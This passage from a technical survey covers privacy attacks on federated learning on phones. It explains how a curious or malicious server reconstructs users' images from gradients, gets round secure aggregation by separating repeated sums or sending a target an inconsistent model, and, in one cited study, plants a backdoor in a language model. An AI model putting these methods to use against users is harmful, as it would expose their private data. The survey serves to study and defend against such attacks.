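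Simulating every step is slow, so one alternative assumes that the line between $w_0$ and $w_T$ contains a model at which the true images give a gradient nearly parallel to the whole update. The attacker searches for that model and the images together. *NL-SME* (2025) uses two such models instead of one, which allows for some of the change in the gradient during training. On CIFAR-100, this raised the average PSNR by 4.65 dB over the one-model method for the same number of gradient calculations, equivalent to cutting the squared error by almost two thirds. Local training therefore makes inversion harder, but how much harder depends partly on how well the attacker approximates that training.

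### Tests on modern networks

Valadi and colleagues asked whether gradient matching still works on networks designed for high accuracy. Part of their motivation was a Swedish hospital project that ended after the data-protection authority warned of such attacks. In all but one validation experiment, the attacker knew the correct labels and worked from an update computed on a single image in a single local step. The server was honest but curious. They also turned off dropout, which could have hindered the attack.

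They tried to find the strongest attack available so that a failed attack would be informative. For the ImageNet tests, they sampled five images and chose the one that leaked most from Swin-T, the most vulnerable network in their preliminary trials. They then ran the attack 30 times on each network from different random starts and searched automatically for the best settings.

They also devised a test that takes less computation because it does not run the full attack. It moves in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each point, it compares the next step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often reduces the mismatch more, an attacker starting from noise has no reason to move towards the true image. Even if random steps rarely do better, the attack may still fail, because the real search can leave the line.

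Three object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph, resisted the attack under normal training. The reconstructions contained only noise or faint overall colour. In the line test, a random step gave a better gradient match than the step towards the true image in 97% of comparisons for YOLOv8-nano, 88% for RetinaNet and 91% for DETR. Between 36% and 52% of the steps towards the true image made the match worse.

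The researchers also tested the detectors with batch normalisation in inference mode, which uses fixed averages in each layer. In training mode, the averages come from the client's current images, so every pixel affects the gradient in a more complicated way. With fixed averages, the attack recovered faint but visible shapes from YOLOv8-nano, and in the line test no random step beat the step towards the image. RetinaNet and DETR still resisted reconstruction. YOLOv8-nano does not normally train in this mode, and the experiment used a version with random initial weights.

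Of the five ImageNet classifiers, tested on 224 × 224 pixel images, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, with rough shapes and colours. SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T revealed traces of overall colour, while MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 gave almost pure noise. Adding a second image to the batch reduced even Swin-T's reconstruction to near noise.

The validation experiment used batches of 16 small CIFAR-10 images and two versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer network. The versions have the same depth, width and capacity, but the first applies normalisation and the activation function before each convolution, and the second applies them after. With normalisation in training mode, the attack recovered images with recognisable content from the first version's gradients but not from the second's. It also recovered such images from the second version when normalisation used fixed averages.

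This last result suggests that Song and colleagues' precaution of freezing the batch-normalisation statistics of pretrained models may make gradient matching easier, because frozen statistics are also fixed averages. Freezing does not always have this effect, as RetinaNet shows, but a developer who uses it should test the resulting network.

The design of a network's first layers also mattered. Swin-T and SwinV2-T both leaked accurate images after the researchers adapted their first layers to CIFAR-10, although SwinV2-T had resisted the attack in its standard form. Attack results from a network modified for small images are therefore weak evidence of how the same network would behave on full-size photographs, and vice versa. The researchers warn that common medical systems, which use small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the configurations that leaked.

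Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction by gradient matching is improbable for modern image classifiers and detectors trained in the usual way. Their evidence is good for the networks they tested, but they used one target image per setting, and choosing that image on Swin-T may have favoured the other networks. They judged success partly by eye because the numerical score also rewarded matching colours. Their conclusion does not cover learned priors, malicious servers, data other than images, or closed-form recovery, which calculates images from a gradient without this kind of search.

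### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way of training the adapters mentioned earlier. Each adapter is a pair of small matrices trained alongside the frozen original weights, so a client sends far fewer numbers. For the vision transformer ViT-Small, full training exposes about 21 million gradient entries, while a fairly large set of adapters exposes about 3.5 million. Guo and colleagues found that attackers could still reconstruct small images from such adapters, but not full-size ImageNet photographs.

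*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why adapters make the attack harder. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and adds numbers, called positional embeddings, that mark where each patch belongs. When these numbers are frozen, the update contains no gradient for them, and an image with its patches in the wrong order can match the update almost as well as the true image. In the paper's attack, the server therefore chooses a model with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The gradients of these embeddings help the attacker put the patches in the right place.

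They combined this change with GIAS and a generator trained on images similar to the client's, but not on the client's own. For single CIFAR-10 images and one local step, the average PSNR rose from 15.8 to 25.9 dB, meaning the typical pixel error fell from about 16% to 5% of the full range. For 128 × 128 pixel images of faces, the average PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 dB. The generator and search method were the same with and without the extra embeddings, so the improvement came from information in the gradient rather than a better prior.

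Another test supports this interpretation. The researchers attacked handwritten characters from FEMNIST using a generator trained on CIFAR's colour photographs, and the extra embeddings raised the score from 11.3 to 22.1 dB. A generator trained on animals and vehicles is unlikely to have produced the right letters without information from the embeddings. Smaller adapters did not remove the risk, since the improvement on CIFAR-10 was still more than 10 dB at the smallest size tested.

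The attack's score on CIFAR-10 fell as batches grew, from 21.0 dB for four images to 13.7 dB for 16 and 11.8 dB for 32. When a client trained on 16 images for two to eight local steps, the attack reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB, though this was still over 2 dB better than without the extra embeddings. The score for a single image also fell, to 17.7 dB, when the model was pretrained on CIFAR instead of ImageNet.

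Badiya and colleagues call their server honest but curious because it follows the training procedure and announces the model's design. The design also has an innocent justification, since accuracy rose slightly, from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on a collection of car photographs. But a server that adds parameters to expose more data does more than passively observe. The server in the feasibility study cannot add parameters this way. A client inspecting Badiya and colleagues' model might find nothing suspicious, which makes their attack harder to rule out than one that fills a layer with strange weights.

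The results are compatible once these differences are taken into account:

| Experiment | Model and image size | Images per update | Local steps | Extra help for the attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Five ImageNet classifiers, 224 × 224 | 1 | 1 | No learned prior | Partly recognisable image from Swin-T only |
| Li and colleagues, diffusion attack | Untrained ResNet-18, 64 × 64 | 30 of one person | 1 | Diffusion model trained on other faces | One realistic face, often with the wrong traits |
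| Badiya and colleagues, single step | ViT-Small with adapters, 32 × 32 | 1 to 4 | 1 | Generator and positional embeddings | Recognisable images |
| Badiya and colleagues, local training | ViT-Small with adapters, 32 × 32 | 16 | 2 to 8 | Generator and positional embeddings | Poor match to the originals |

Phones fall between these conditions. With Song and colleagues' settings, a FLAIR user with four photographs takes two local steps on the same four pictures. The attack on adapters worked with four images in a single step, and two steps take little compute to simulate. A user with 180 photographs takes 24 steps on batches of 16, which is well beyond anything these attacks reconstructed clearly. The users with the fewest photographs are therefore probably the most exposed to gradient matching.

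## Exact image recovery from a fully connected first layer

In gradient matching, the server guesses images and tests each guess against the client's gradient. If the model begins with a fully connected layer, the server can sometimes calculate the images directly from the gradient, without assuming anything about what photographs look like.

### Dividing one gradient by another

For an image $x$, neuron $j$ in a fully connected layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a bias, giving $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. If $z_j$ is positive, the image activates the neuron and the ReLU outputs $z_j$. Otherwise, the ReLU outputs zero. When $z_j$ is negative, a small change to the neuron's weights leaves the output at zero, so the image contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient.

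Let the sensitivity $c$ be the rate at which the model's error rises as $z_j$ rises. Increasing the bias by a small amount raises $z_j$ by that amount, while increasing one pixel's weight raises $z_j$ by that amount times the pixel's value. If only one image activates the neuron, its gradients are therefore

$$\nabla_{w_j} = c\,x, \qquad \nabla_{b_j} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\nabla_{w_j}}{\nabla_{b_j}} = x.$$

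The server does not know $c$, but $c$ cancels in the division and leaves every pixel of the image.

If several images activate the neuron, their contributions add up, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_{w_j}}{\nabla_{b_j}} = \frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_i c_{ij}},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the sensitivity for image $i$. This is a mixture of the images whose proportions sum to one, as Bouros and Liavas point out. Some proportions can be negative, because a higher $z_j$ may increase the error on one image and reduce it on another. The mixture can then contain pixel values that no real image has.

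To recover an image by division, the server needs a neuron that activates for that image alone. Real images have a lot in common, so a neuron with random weights tends to activate for nearly all of them or for very few. Neurons that activate for few images sometimes activate for only one. If each of 100 images instead had an independent 50% chance of activating a neuron, the probability that exactly one did so would be about $10^{-28}$.

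A neuron also cannot respond to an image alone if that image lies in the interior of the region spanned by the others in the batch. For example, suppose each image is a single number and the batch contains 2, 3 and 5. A neuron responds either to all numbers above some threshold or to all numbers below it, so any neuron that responds to 3 also responds to 2 or 5.

### Recovering, subtracting and repeating

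Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi overcome this limit by removing each image from the gradient after recovering it. Suppose a client's batch consists of two one-number images, A = 2 and B = 5. Only A activates neuron 1, with a sensitivity of 0.3. Both images activate neuron 2, with sensitivities of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
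| Neuron 2 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 without A | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 5 |

Neuron 1 reveals A. The ratio at neuron 2 is 4, which matches neither image, but subtracting A's contribution leaves only B's, and the ratio becomes 5. In a larger batch, each subtraction can isolate further images, whose contributions can be subtracted in turn.

The subtraction requires A's sensitivity at neuron 2, which the client never sends. The server can calculate it by running A through its own copy of the model. This gives the predicted probability of each class, leaving A's label as the only unknown. With two classes and a predicted probability of 0.5 for each, one label might imply a sensitivity of +0.3 at neuron 1 and the other −0.3. The bias gradient at neuron 1 is +0.3, so the first label is correct. With that label, the server's copy of the model gives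 A's sensitivity at neuron 2 as 0.1. The calculation also uses the batch size, because the client averages the gradient over its images.

A false recovery would introduce an error into every later subtraction, so the attack uses the same comparison to check each candidate. For example, the server rejects the candidate 4, the ratio at neuron 2 before the subtraction, because running it through the model with either label would give the observed bias gradient only by coincidence. A genuine image is often the only one activating each of several neurons, and its predicted sensitivities have to match at all of them. The check is especially useful for tables of numbers because, as Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Guessing*, a person can rarely tell a correct reconstruction from a wrong one by looking at it.

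*ARES* (2026) had already combined recovery with subtraction, but in that attack the server imposes a suitable pattern of activations on the layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also design altered models, but their cascade can start in an ordinary network with random weights. In one run with 256 images and 1,024 neurons, five successive passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images. The cascade then stalled at 61 images because no remaining neuron isolated another one.

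The images recovered first were atypical, such as unusually dark pictures from ImageNet, because they activated neurons that the other images did not. On a phone, the photo least like the user's other photos may therefore be the most exposed.

### How large a batch the attacks can recover

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that an honest-but-curious server using the cascade recovers, on average, 94% to 100% of the images in each ImageNet batch, at batch sizes up to 128. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons with random initial weights, and the server saw one FedSGD gradient.

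| Data | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Smartphone motion-sensor data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The two CIFAR datasets contain similar images, yet the results at 128 differ by a third. Near the limit, a cascade may finish or stall early, so the averages probably depend heavily on which batches and initial weights the researchers drew.

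The first attack to recover whole batches exactly from an unaltered model was *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024), which does not need isolated images. It treats the layer's whole weight gradient as one matrix,

$$\nabla_W = C X^{\top},$$

where each column of $C$ contains one image's sensitivities at all the neurons and each row of $X^{\top}$ is an image. Ordinary linear algebra can split $\nabla_W$ into two factors of the right size, but there are infinitely many ways to do so. ReLU helps to identify the right one. At the start of training, about half the entries of $C$ are zero, and a wrong split mixes the columns and fills in most of the zeros.

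For a batch of $b$ images, the attack picks $b-1$ neurons at random. If one image activates none of them and the other images have sufficiently different sensitivities at those neurons, solving a small system of equations gives that image's column of $C$ up to a scale factor, which can be found from the bias gradients. The chance of picking a suitable group is about $b/2^{b-1}$. Recovering 16 images requires trying about 180,000 random groups on average, and this number roughly doubles with each additional image. The attack recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 ImageNet images in two to three minutes per batch, but its practical limit was about 25 images per batch.

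*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random picks with a search that adjusts each guess to produce as many zeros as possible. With 1,000 neurons, it recovered every CIFAR-10 batch of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi present their cascade attack as a large advance on *SPEAR++*. On ImageNet, it recovers most images at a batch size where *SPEAR++* would probably fail at the same width. But *SPEAR++* was tested on CIFAR-10, where the cascade recovered only two thirds of the images at a batch size of 128. The measures also differ, and *SPEAR++* counts a batch as recovered only if the average quality of its images is nearly perfect. The cascade can recover some images from a batch too large to recover completely. But it has no published results at a width of 4,000,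 so it is unclear which attack is stronger on wide networks.

### Photographs from one user

Shared labels offer no protection against exact recovery, although they made gradient matching much less accurate. In a test where all 20 images in each batch belonged to one class, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 98 of 100 batches. Repeated labels do not disrupt the cascade either, because it determines each label at neurons that only one image activates.

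Near-identical photographs are hard to isolate because they activate almost the same neurons. But as with gradient matching, this may not protect the user, because a mixture of them resembles each one unless its proportions are extreme. For example, two one-number images of 5.0 and 5.1 with sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.2 give a ratio of about 5.07. The automatic check should reject a mixture of such photographs, but a person could still recognise the scene.

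### Several local steps

Local training weakens exact recovery much less than it weakens gradient matching. The first layer's weights change at every step, but its input is always the client's images. If $C_\tau$ contains the sensitivities at step $\tau$ and the client uses all its images in every step, the total change in the weights is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_\tau C_\tau X^{\top} = -\eta\Bigl(\sum_\tau C_\tau\Bigr)X^{\top}.$$

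The sum has the same form as a single gradient. If the same images activate each neuron throughout training, the sum also has zeros in the same places. The formula also covers small batches if the sensitivity is set to zero for every image that a step leaves out.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested this with 20 images per client. They recovered 90% of batches after 50 steps on all the images, and 97% after 80 steps on batches of five. Bakarsky and colleagues attacked clients that each made 15 passes over 150 images in batches of 30, or 75 steps. With 4,000 neurons, they recovered 92% of these clients' datasets, although they accepted visible imperfections in this test.

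Simple division still works after several plain gradient steps if only one image activates a neuron throughout. Subtraction is the difficult step in the cascade, because the server has to work out how the image's sensitivities changed as the client's model changed. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave this to future work.

### Convolutional first layers

Most image models start with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. On a 224 × 224 photograph it can process about 50,000 overlapping patches, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives a mixture of patches, even if the batch contains only one photograph. A layer of 64 such filters yields fewer than 2,000 gradient values, whereas the photograph has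 about 150,000 pixel values.

Many convolutional networks have a fully connected layer after the convolutional layers, but its input is a set of features computed from the photograph. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers these features by division for a single image. The attack then works backwards through the convolutional layers, using each layer's weights and gradients to calculate its input. The paper also extends the method to small batches.

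Dimitrov and colleagues tried a different approach on VGG16, an older image network whose first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs. From batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, they recovered the layer's inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. They then searched for images that would produce those inputs. The resulting images were only approximate, but they were closer to the originals than those from ordinary gradient matching, with a perceptual distance of 0.36 instead of 0.56.

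### Which phone models are exposed

There appears to be no public survey of the first layers of models used on phones, but a fully connected first layer is unlikely for full-size photographs because it would be so large. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a layer of 1,000 neurons would have about 150 million weights, seven times as many as the entire ViT-Small model, and each update would take up about 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

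A fully connected first layer is more plausible in models that use motion sensors. A model that recognises walking or climbing stairs may take a few hundred measurements as input, so the layer is small and practical. The cascade recovered every record in batches of 64 from smartphone data of this kind. Keyboard models usually start with an embedding layer, whose gradient can reveal the user's words without any of these methods.

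All three attacks also depend on the activation function. Without ReLU or something similar, nearly every example affects every neuron, so the zeros the attacks need disappear. The mixtures remain, and Bouros and Liavas use them to narrow the search in gradient matching.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also ran their experiments in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas phones normally train with 32 bits or fewer. Rounding errors would carry over from one subtraction to the next, so the cascade might stop earlier on a real phone. They report results on unaltered models only for random initial weights, though Dimitrov and colleagues found that their own attack still worked well on a trained digit classifier.

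### Why gradient matching can still fail

These results are consistent with the finding by Valadi and colleagues that gradient matching mostly fails on modern image networks, because the exact attacks need a first layer in which each neuron is connected to the whole image. Those networks process small patches with shared weights, so their first-layer gradients do not contain separate copies of whole images. Valadi and colleagues excluded closed-form attacks partly because these usually require a server that alters the model. The three exact attacks described here work without altering the model but need a suitable network.

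Dimitrov and colleagues tested gradient matching and their own exact attack on recovering a batch of 20 ImageNet images from the gradient of a fully connected network. Gradient matching reached 19.6 dB with the correct labels, while the exact attack reached 124 dB without them. Gradient matching therefore failed even though the gradient determined the images almost perfectly. When a more direct calculation is possible, a failed search is weak evidence that a gradient is safe. None of these attacks provides such a calculation for batches of full-size photographs in modern convolutional networks and vision transformers, so the negative results remain the better guide to those models.

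## Secure aggregation and what the sum still reveals

The server needs only the sum of the cohort's updates to update the shared model, whereas most of the attacks described so far need a single phone's update. With secure aggregation, each phone masks its update by adding random numbers that cancel when the server sums the updates from the whole cohort.

### How the masks cancel

In the text-message example, phones A, B and C had updates of +4, +1 and −1 and held 10, 30 and 60 messages. Each phone multiplies its update by its number of messages, giving 40, 30 and −60. The server needs only their sum, 10, which it divides by 100 messages to get the average update of 0.1.

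Before sending anything, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,190 becomes 190 and −60 becomes 940. Suppose the masks are 700 for phones A and B, 450 for A and C, and 820 for B and C.

| Phone | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | + 700 + 450 | 190 |
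| B | 30 | − 700 + 820 | 150 |
| C | −60 | − 450 − 820 | 670 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 1,010, which wraps to 10 |

Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so A would be just as likely to send 190 if its true value were 500. The server learns nothing from any one of the three messages, but their sum is exact.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed this protocol for updates with many entries, which the phones first convert to whole numbers. Exchanging a separate mask for every entry would require a lot of communication. In the version that *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes, each pair instead agrees on a short random seed, from which both phones generate the same masks. A cohort of 500 phones still has 124,750 pairs that must each agree on a seed. According to the survey *Privacy-Preserving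 Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022), later protocols such as SecAgg+ reduce that number by having each phone share masks with only some of the others.

### Dropouts, collusion and the minimum cohort

Phones often disconnect. If A disconnects after agreeing on its masks, the messages from B and C add up to 820, although their true total is −30, or 970 after wrapping. The difference of 150 comes from A's masks, which no longer cancel.

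In case a phone drops out, each phone splits its seeds into pieces beforehand and distributes them among the cohort. With Shamir's secret sharing, anyone with at least $t$ pieces can rebuild a seed, while fewer than $t$ pieces reveal nothing about it. When A drops out, the server collects pieces from the remaining phones, rebuilds A's masks and corrects the sum.

But A may only be slow. If its message of 190 arrives after the server has rebuilt A's masks, the server could subtract them and learn A's value of 40. To prevent this, each phone also adds a private mask, as *SAFELearning* (2021) explains, and splits that mask's seed into pieces too. If a phone has dropped out, the others release their pieces of its pairwise seeds. If its message has arrived, they release their pieces of its private seed. An honest phone never releases both kinds of pieces for the same phone.

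A dishonest server might tell some phones that A had dropped out and the rest that it had not. To unmask A, the server would need $t$ pieces of each kind. In a cohort of $n$ phones, each honest phone supplies a piece of one kind and each of the $m$ colluding phones can supply both, so $n + m$ pieces are available. The attack fails if $2t > n + m$. The best-known version of the protocol tolerates collusion by just under a third of the cohort, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese note in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021).

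If C gives the server its value and its masks, the server can learn that A and B add up to 70, but the mask between A and B still hides their separate values. If B colludes as well, the server can subtract the two known values from the sum to get A's 40, and no masking scheme can prevent that. A server might try to create this situation by filling the cohort with fake phones. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the protocol therefore assumes a public-key infrastructure, which ties each phone to an authenticated key.

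Some other schemes fail much more easily. *DSFL* (2025) examines one in which each user splits an update between two servers that are supposed not to cooperate. If a single user also gives the first server the second part of its update, that server can calculate every other user's update.

The protocol also enforces a minimum cohort size. If it starts with 500 phones and tolerates up to 100 dropouts, the server gets either a sum of at least 400 updates or nothing.

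When these conditions hold, the server and the other phones get no information about an individual update beyond what the sum reveals. The protocol does not hide the sum or the new shared model, and the server can usually identify which phones took part.

### Which attacks the masks stop

*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested membership inference on individual messages from clients training on CIFAR-10. In one setting, when the attacker judged that an example was in the training data, it was correct about 70% of the time without masks and 50% with them, which is no better than guessing. This confirms that a masked message is useless to an attacker on its own, but the attacker did not use the sum.

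The table shows what remains of the earlier attacks when the server follows the protocol and sees only sums.

| Attack | What the server can still get |
|---|---|
| Recognising a person's update or linking it to earlier ones | No individual update to compare |
| Counting labels from the last layer | Counts for the whole cohort |
| Inferring a trait | A weaker signal from an unknown member of the cohort |
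| Gradient matching | A mixture of everybody's images, usually too many to separate |
| Exact recovery from a fully connected layer | Possibly some images without names, if the cohort holds few |
| Inferring participation from the shared model | The same as without secure aggregation |

In FedSGD, the weighted sum of the clients' gradients is the gradient that one client would compute if it held everyone's images. From 32 phones with four images each, the server therefore gets the gradient of a batch of 128 images. The cascade attack recovered about 95% of ImageNet photographs from batches of that size. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi assume that the server sees a single client's gradient, so they did not test the attack on a sum from many clients. The rounding before masking might stop the cascade early. Five hundred phones with eight photos each would contribute 4,000 images, far more than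 any of the exact attacks has recovered. The server also would not know whose images it had recovered, although a photograph of a face or a document may identify its owner.

### What a single sum reveals

A large cohort protects its members only if their contributions are of similar size. Suppose one FLAIR user trains on 512 photos and 49 others train on four each. FedAvg weights each update by its number of training examples, so the first user's update gets 72% of the weight in the average. Limiting the length or the weight of each update reduces this imbalance.

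Even with equal weights, part of the sum can come from just one person. If only one of 500 people typed an unusual surname, the sum contains that person's exact changes to the surname's entries in the embedding layer. This reveals to the server that somebody typed the surname, but not who.

Adding even a few users to the sum makes images much harder to reconstruct. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) ran the original attack of Zhu, Liu and Han on summed gradients from users with one CIFAR-100 picture each. The best reconstruction scored 36.5 dB with one user, 18.8 dB with two, 13.9 dB with four and 6.1 dB with 32. The score at four users was close to that of a plain grey rectangle. However, this was an early attack, and the exact methods can separate many more images in a suitable network.

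Traits can still be detectable in larger sums. Melis and colleagues detected a particular face in merged updates from 12 participants. Lam and colleagues ran a similar test on FedAvg updates to a gender classifier, looking for photographs of people of a particular race, and the AUC fell quickly as the number of users in the sum grew. In both tests, only the target had a substantial share of photographs with the trait. In a real cohort, several people usually have the trait, and the server would not know which of them had produced the signal.

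Outside federated learning, *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) tested whether summed location data reveal that a given person is in the group. With 100 people per group, an attacker who already knew the movements of a small set of users, including the target, reached an AUC of 0.83. Group size strongly affected the result.

Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) measured the benefit of secure aggregation directly in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, although their participants were medical sites. They combined the sites' summaries of gene activity into a small set of common patterns. Their attack relies on these patterns fitting the donors who helped to form them slightly better than they fit other people. The AUC for detecting a donor was 0.91 when the server saw each site's summary and 0.61 when it saw only the combined result. On phones,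 each update comes from one person, so secure aggregation has more to hide than it did in this study.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a server that reconstructs information from gradients to plant a backdoor, a hidden unwanted behaviour, in a question-answering language model. The server still learned about the general distribution of the training data when it could see only summed gradients. Secure aggregation is not meant to hide this distribution, since the shared model has to learn it too.

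### Why other people's updates are not enough noise

To the server, everyone else's updates act as noise that hides one person's, but this noise can be too weak to hide it completely. In the food example, two users' expected bias gradients were −0.3 and +0.3. Suppose the server tries to determine which of them is in a cohort with 100 others, whose values have a standard deviation of 0.3. The sum of the others then has a standard deviation of 3. The gap of 0.6 between the two users is only 0.2 standard deviations, so the server's best guess is wrong 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

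But an update has many entries. If the server knows what to expect from both users in 100 equally informative, independent entries, the combined gap grows by a factor of $\sqrt{100}$, to two standard deviations, and the guess is wrong 16% of the time. With 1,000 such entries, it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, put this argument in general form. They consider a server that knows two possible updates and must decide which one a client contributed. Let $d$ be the number of parameters, $n$ the number of other clients and $\Delta$ the gap between the two updates in standard deviations of the noise. If the others' sum is approximately Gaussian and all updates obey the same limit on length, the most distinguishable pair satisfies

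$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the server sets its threshold so that both kinds of error are equally common. With a million parameters, $\Delta$ can be as small as 1 only if at least four million other clients take part in the same round. The server would then still be right 69% of the time. Splitting the model into pieces and aggregating each separately doesn't help, because the server can combine the evidence from all the pieces.

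Ngo and colleagues also tested this with a 210-parameter FedAvg model that predicts income from census records. Each round drew 60 to 90 of 100 clients. The server simulated 25,000 client updates to estimate the distribution of the noise. It then chose the most distinguishable pair from 5,000 simulated updates and tried to identify which of the two was in the sum. After a single round, the false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5% at the same time. Increasing the cohort from 60 to 90 made little difference, and the error rates were even lower for a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters.

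This is a worst-case test. The server had both candidate updates in full, whereas an attacker with a target's public photos can only approximate the update that the target's phone will compute from other photos. The formula also allows the two updates to differ in directions in which other clients hardly vary. Real updates may not differ in this way, which would make the noise more effective than $d/n$ suggests. The result therefore doesn't show that a server can extract an unknown person's data from a sum of 90 updates. However, the cohort's size can't be treated as a privacy guarantee, because a sum that prevents image reconstruction may still let a well-informed attacker confirm a suspicion. A formal guarantee requires deliberate noise, which clients can add before masking.

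### Separating repeated sums

If the cohort changes from round to round, the server can compare the sums. Suppose phones A, B and C each send the same value whenever they take part, and the server sees

$$A + B = 5, \qquad B + C = 7, \qquad A + C = 6.$$

Adding the three equations counts each phone's value twice, so $A + B + C = 9$. Subtracting each sum from 9 gives $A = 2$, $B = 3$ and $C = 4$. The masks worked in every round, but together the sums revealed all three values.

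The calculation needs at least as many different sums as there are phones, and the server must know who took part in each. Lam and colleagues showed that the server can sometimes work out the participation record itself. They write the sums as

$$G = P X,$$

where each row of $G$ is one round's sum, each row of $X$ is one user's update, and $P$ contains a 1 wherever a user took part in a round and a 0 elsewhere. In the example, A's column of $P$ is (1, 0, 1). When there are enough rounds, every true column can be built by combining the columns of $G$, and few other patterns of zeros and ones can.

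Lam and colleagues narrowed the search using device analytics, which operators collect for purposes such as checking that training does not drain batteries. These logs might show that a phone trained three times in rounds 1 to 10 and once in rounds 11 to 20. For each user, a solver looks for a pattern of zeros and ones that fits both the sums and these counts. In simulations with 1,024 users, a tenth of whom joined each round, it recovered every participation record exactly from 2,048 rounds. It needed more rounds when the logs were less detailed. The server normally selects the cohort, so it may already know $P$ and only have to solve the equations.

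A harder problem is that $X$ changes between rounds. In their main tests, Lam and colleagues had the server send the same model in every round, which makes each user's updates similar but also stops training from progressing. They then let the model change normally, with 100 users over 200 rounds. With 64 images per user, batches of eight and a learning rate of 0.001, the solver recovered all the participation records when users trained for one or two local epochs per round, 30% with four epochs and none with eight. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attack typically failed even with few epochs.

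*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes an attack in which the server tries to infer which clients have a particular image in their training data. In each round, the server uses auxiliary data to train a linear classifier that separates updates computed with the image from updates computed without it. The classifier scores an update by taking a weighted sum of its entries, so the score of the summed updates equals the sum of the clients' scores. The server can therefore solve for one score per client instead of the thousands of entries in each client's update.

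In the worked example, A, B and C could be the phones' scores, and C, with a score of 4, would be the most likely to have the image. Real scores vary between rounds, so the attack estimates each client's average score and gives more weight to rounds where the classifier separates the two cases well. Early rounds are usually the most informative, because an image has less influence once the model has learned from it.

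Kerkouche and colleagues simulated 50 clients, five of which had the image, with ten clients taking part in each of 300 rounds. The server followed the protocol, and the model changed normally. The attack's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that had the image with the share of image holders it found, reached 0.86. Accuracy fell when clients had more images or when there were 100 or 200 clients. An operator might also use the method legitimately, to identify clients that send harmful updates to sabotage training.

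This attack needs about twice as many rounds as there are clients. With a million phones, it would need about two million rounds, while cross-device training usually takes 500 to 10,000. Most phones would also appear only once or not at all, so the equations would have far more unknowns than sums. Pasquini and colleagues rule out Lam and colleagues' method for large deployments for this reason.

A server could confine training to a small pool of phones. To repeat the 200-round experiment with 100 phones and ten per round, it would need about 20 contributions from each phone. If the phones' software allowed one contribution every 144 hours, as in the example for Google's earlier Gboard system, collecting them would take 120 days. By then the owners would have typed new messages, which would also have changed their updates. Separating sums is therefore a serious concern for small, stable groups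 and much less of one for a large population of phones.

Institutions, unlike phones, can protect themselves by all taking part in every round. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a project in which pharmaceutical companies trained a model together. As long as no company misses a round, the server receives only $A + B + C$, and nobody can attribute a finding to one company by comparing sums with different members.

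### Models that single out one phone

A malicious server can get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography, because each phone's update depends on the model the server sends. In an attack that Pasquini and colleagues call model inconsistency, the server sends the ordinary model to the target and an altered one to everyone else. In the altered model, the ReLU functions output zero for every input, so training produces zero gradients. The masks still cancel, but the other phones add nothing to the sum, which leaves only the target's update. In the text-message example, B and C would both contribute 0, and the sum would be A's 40.

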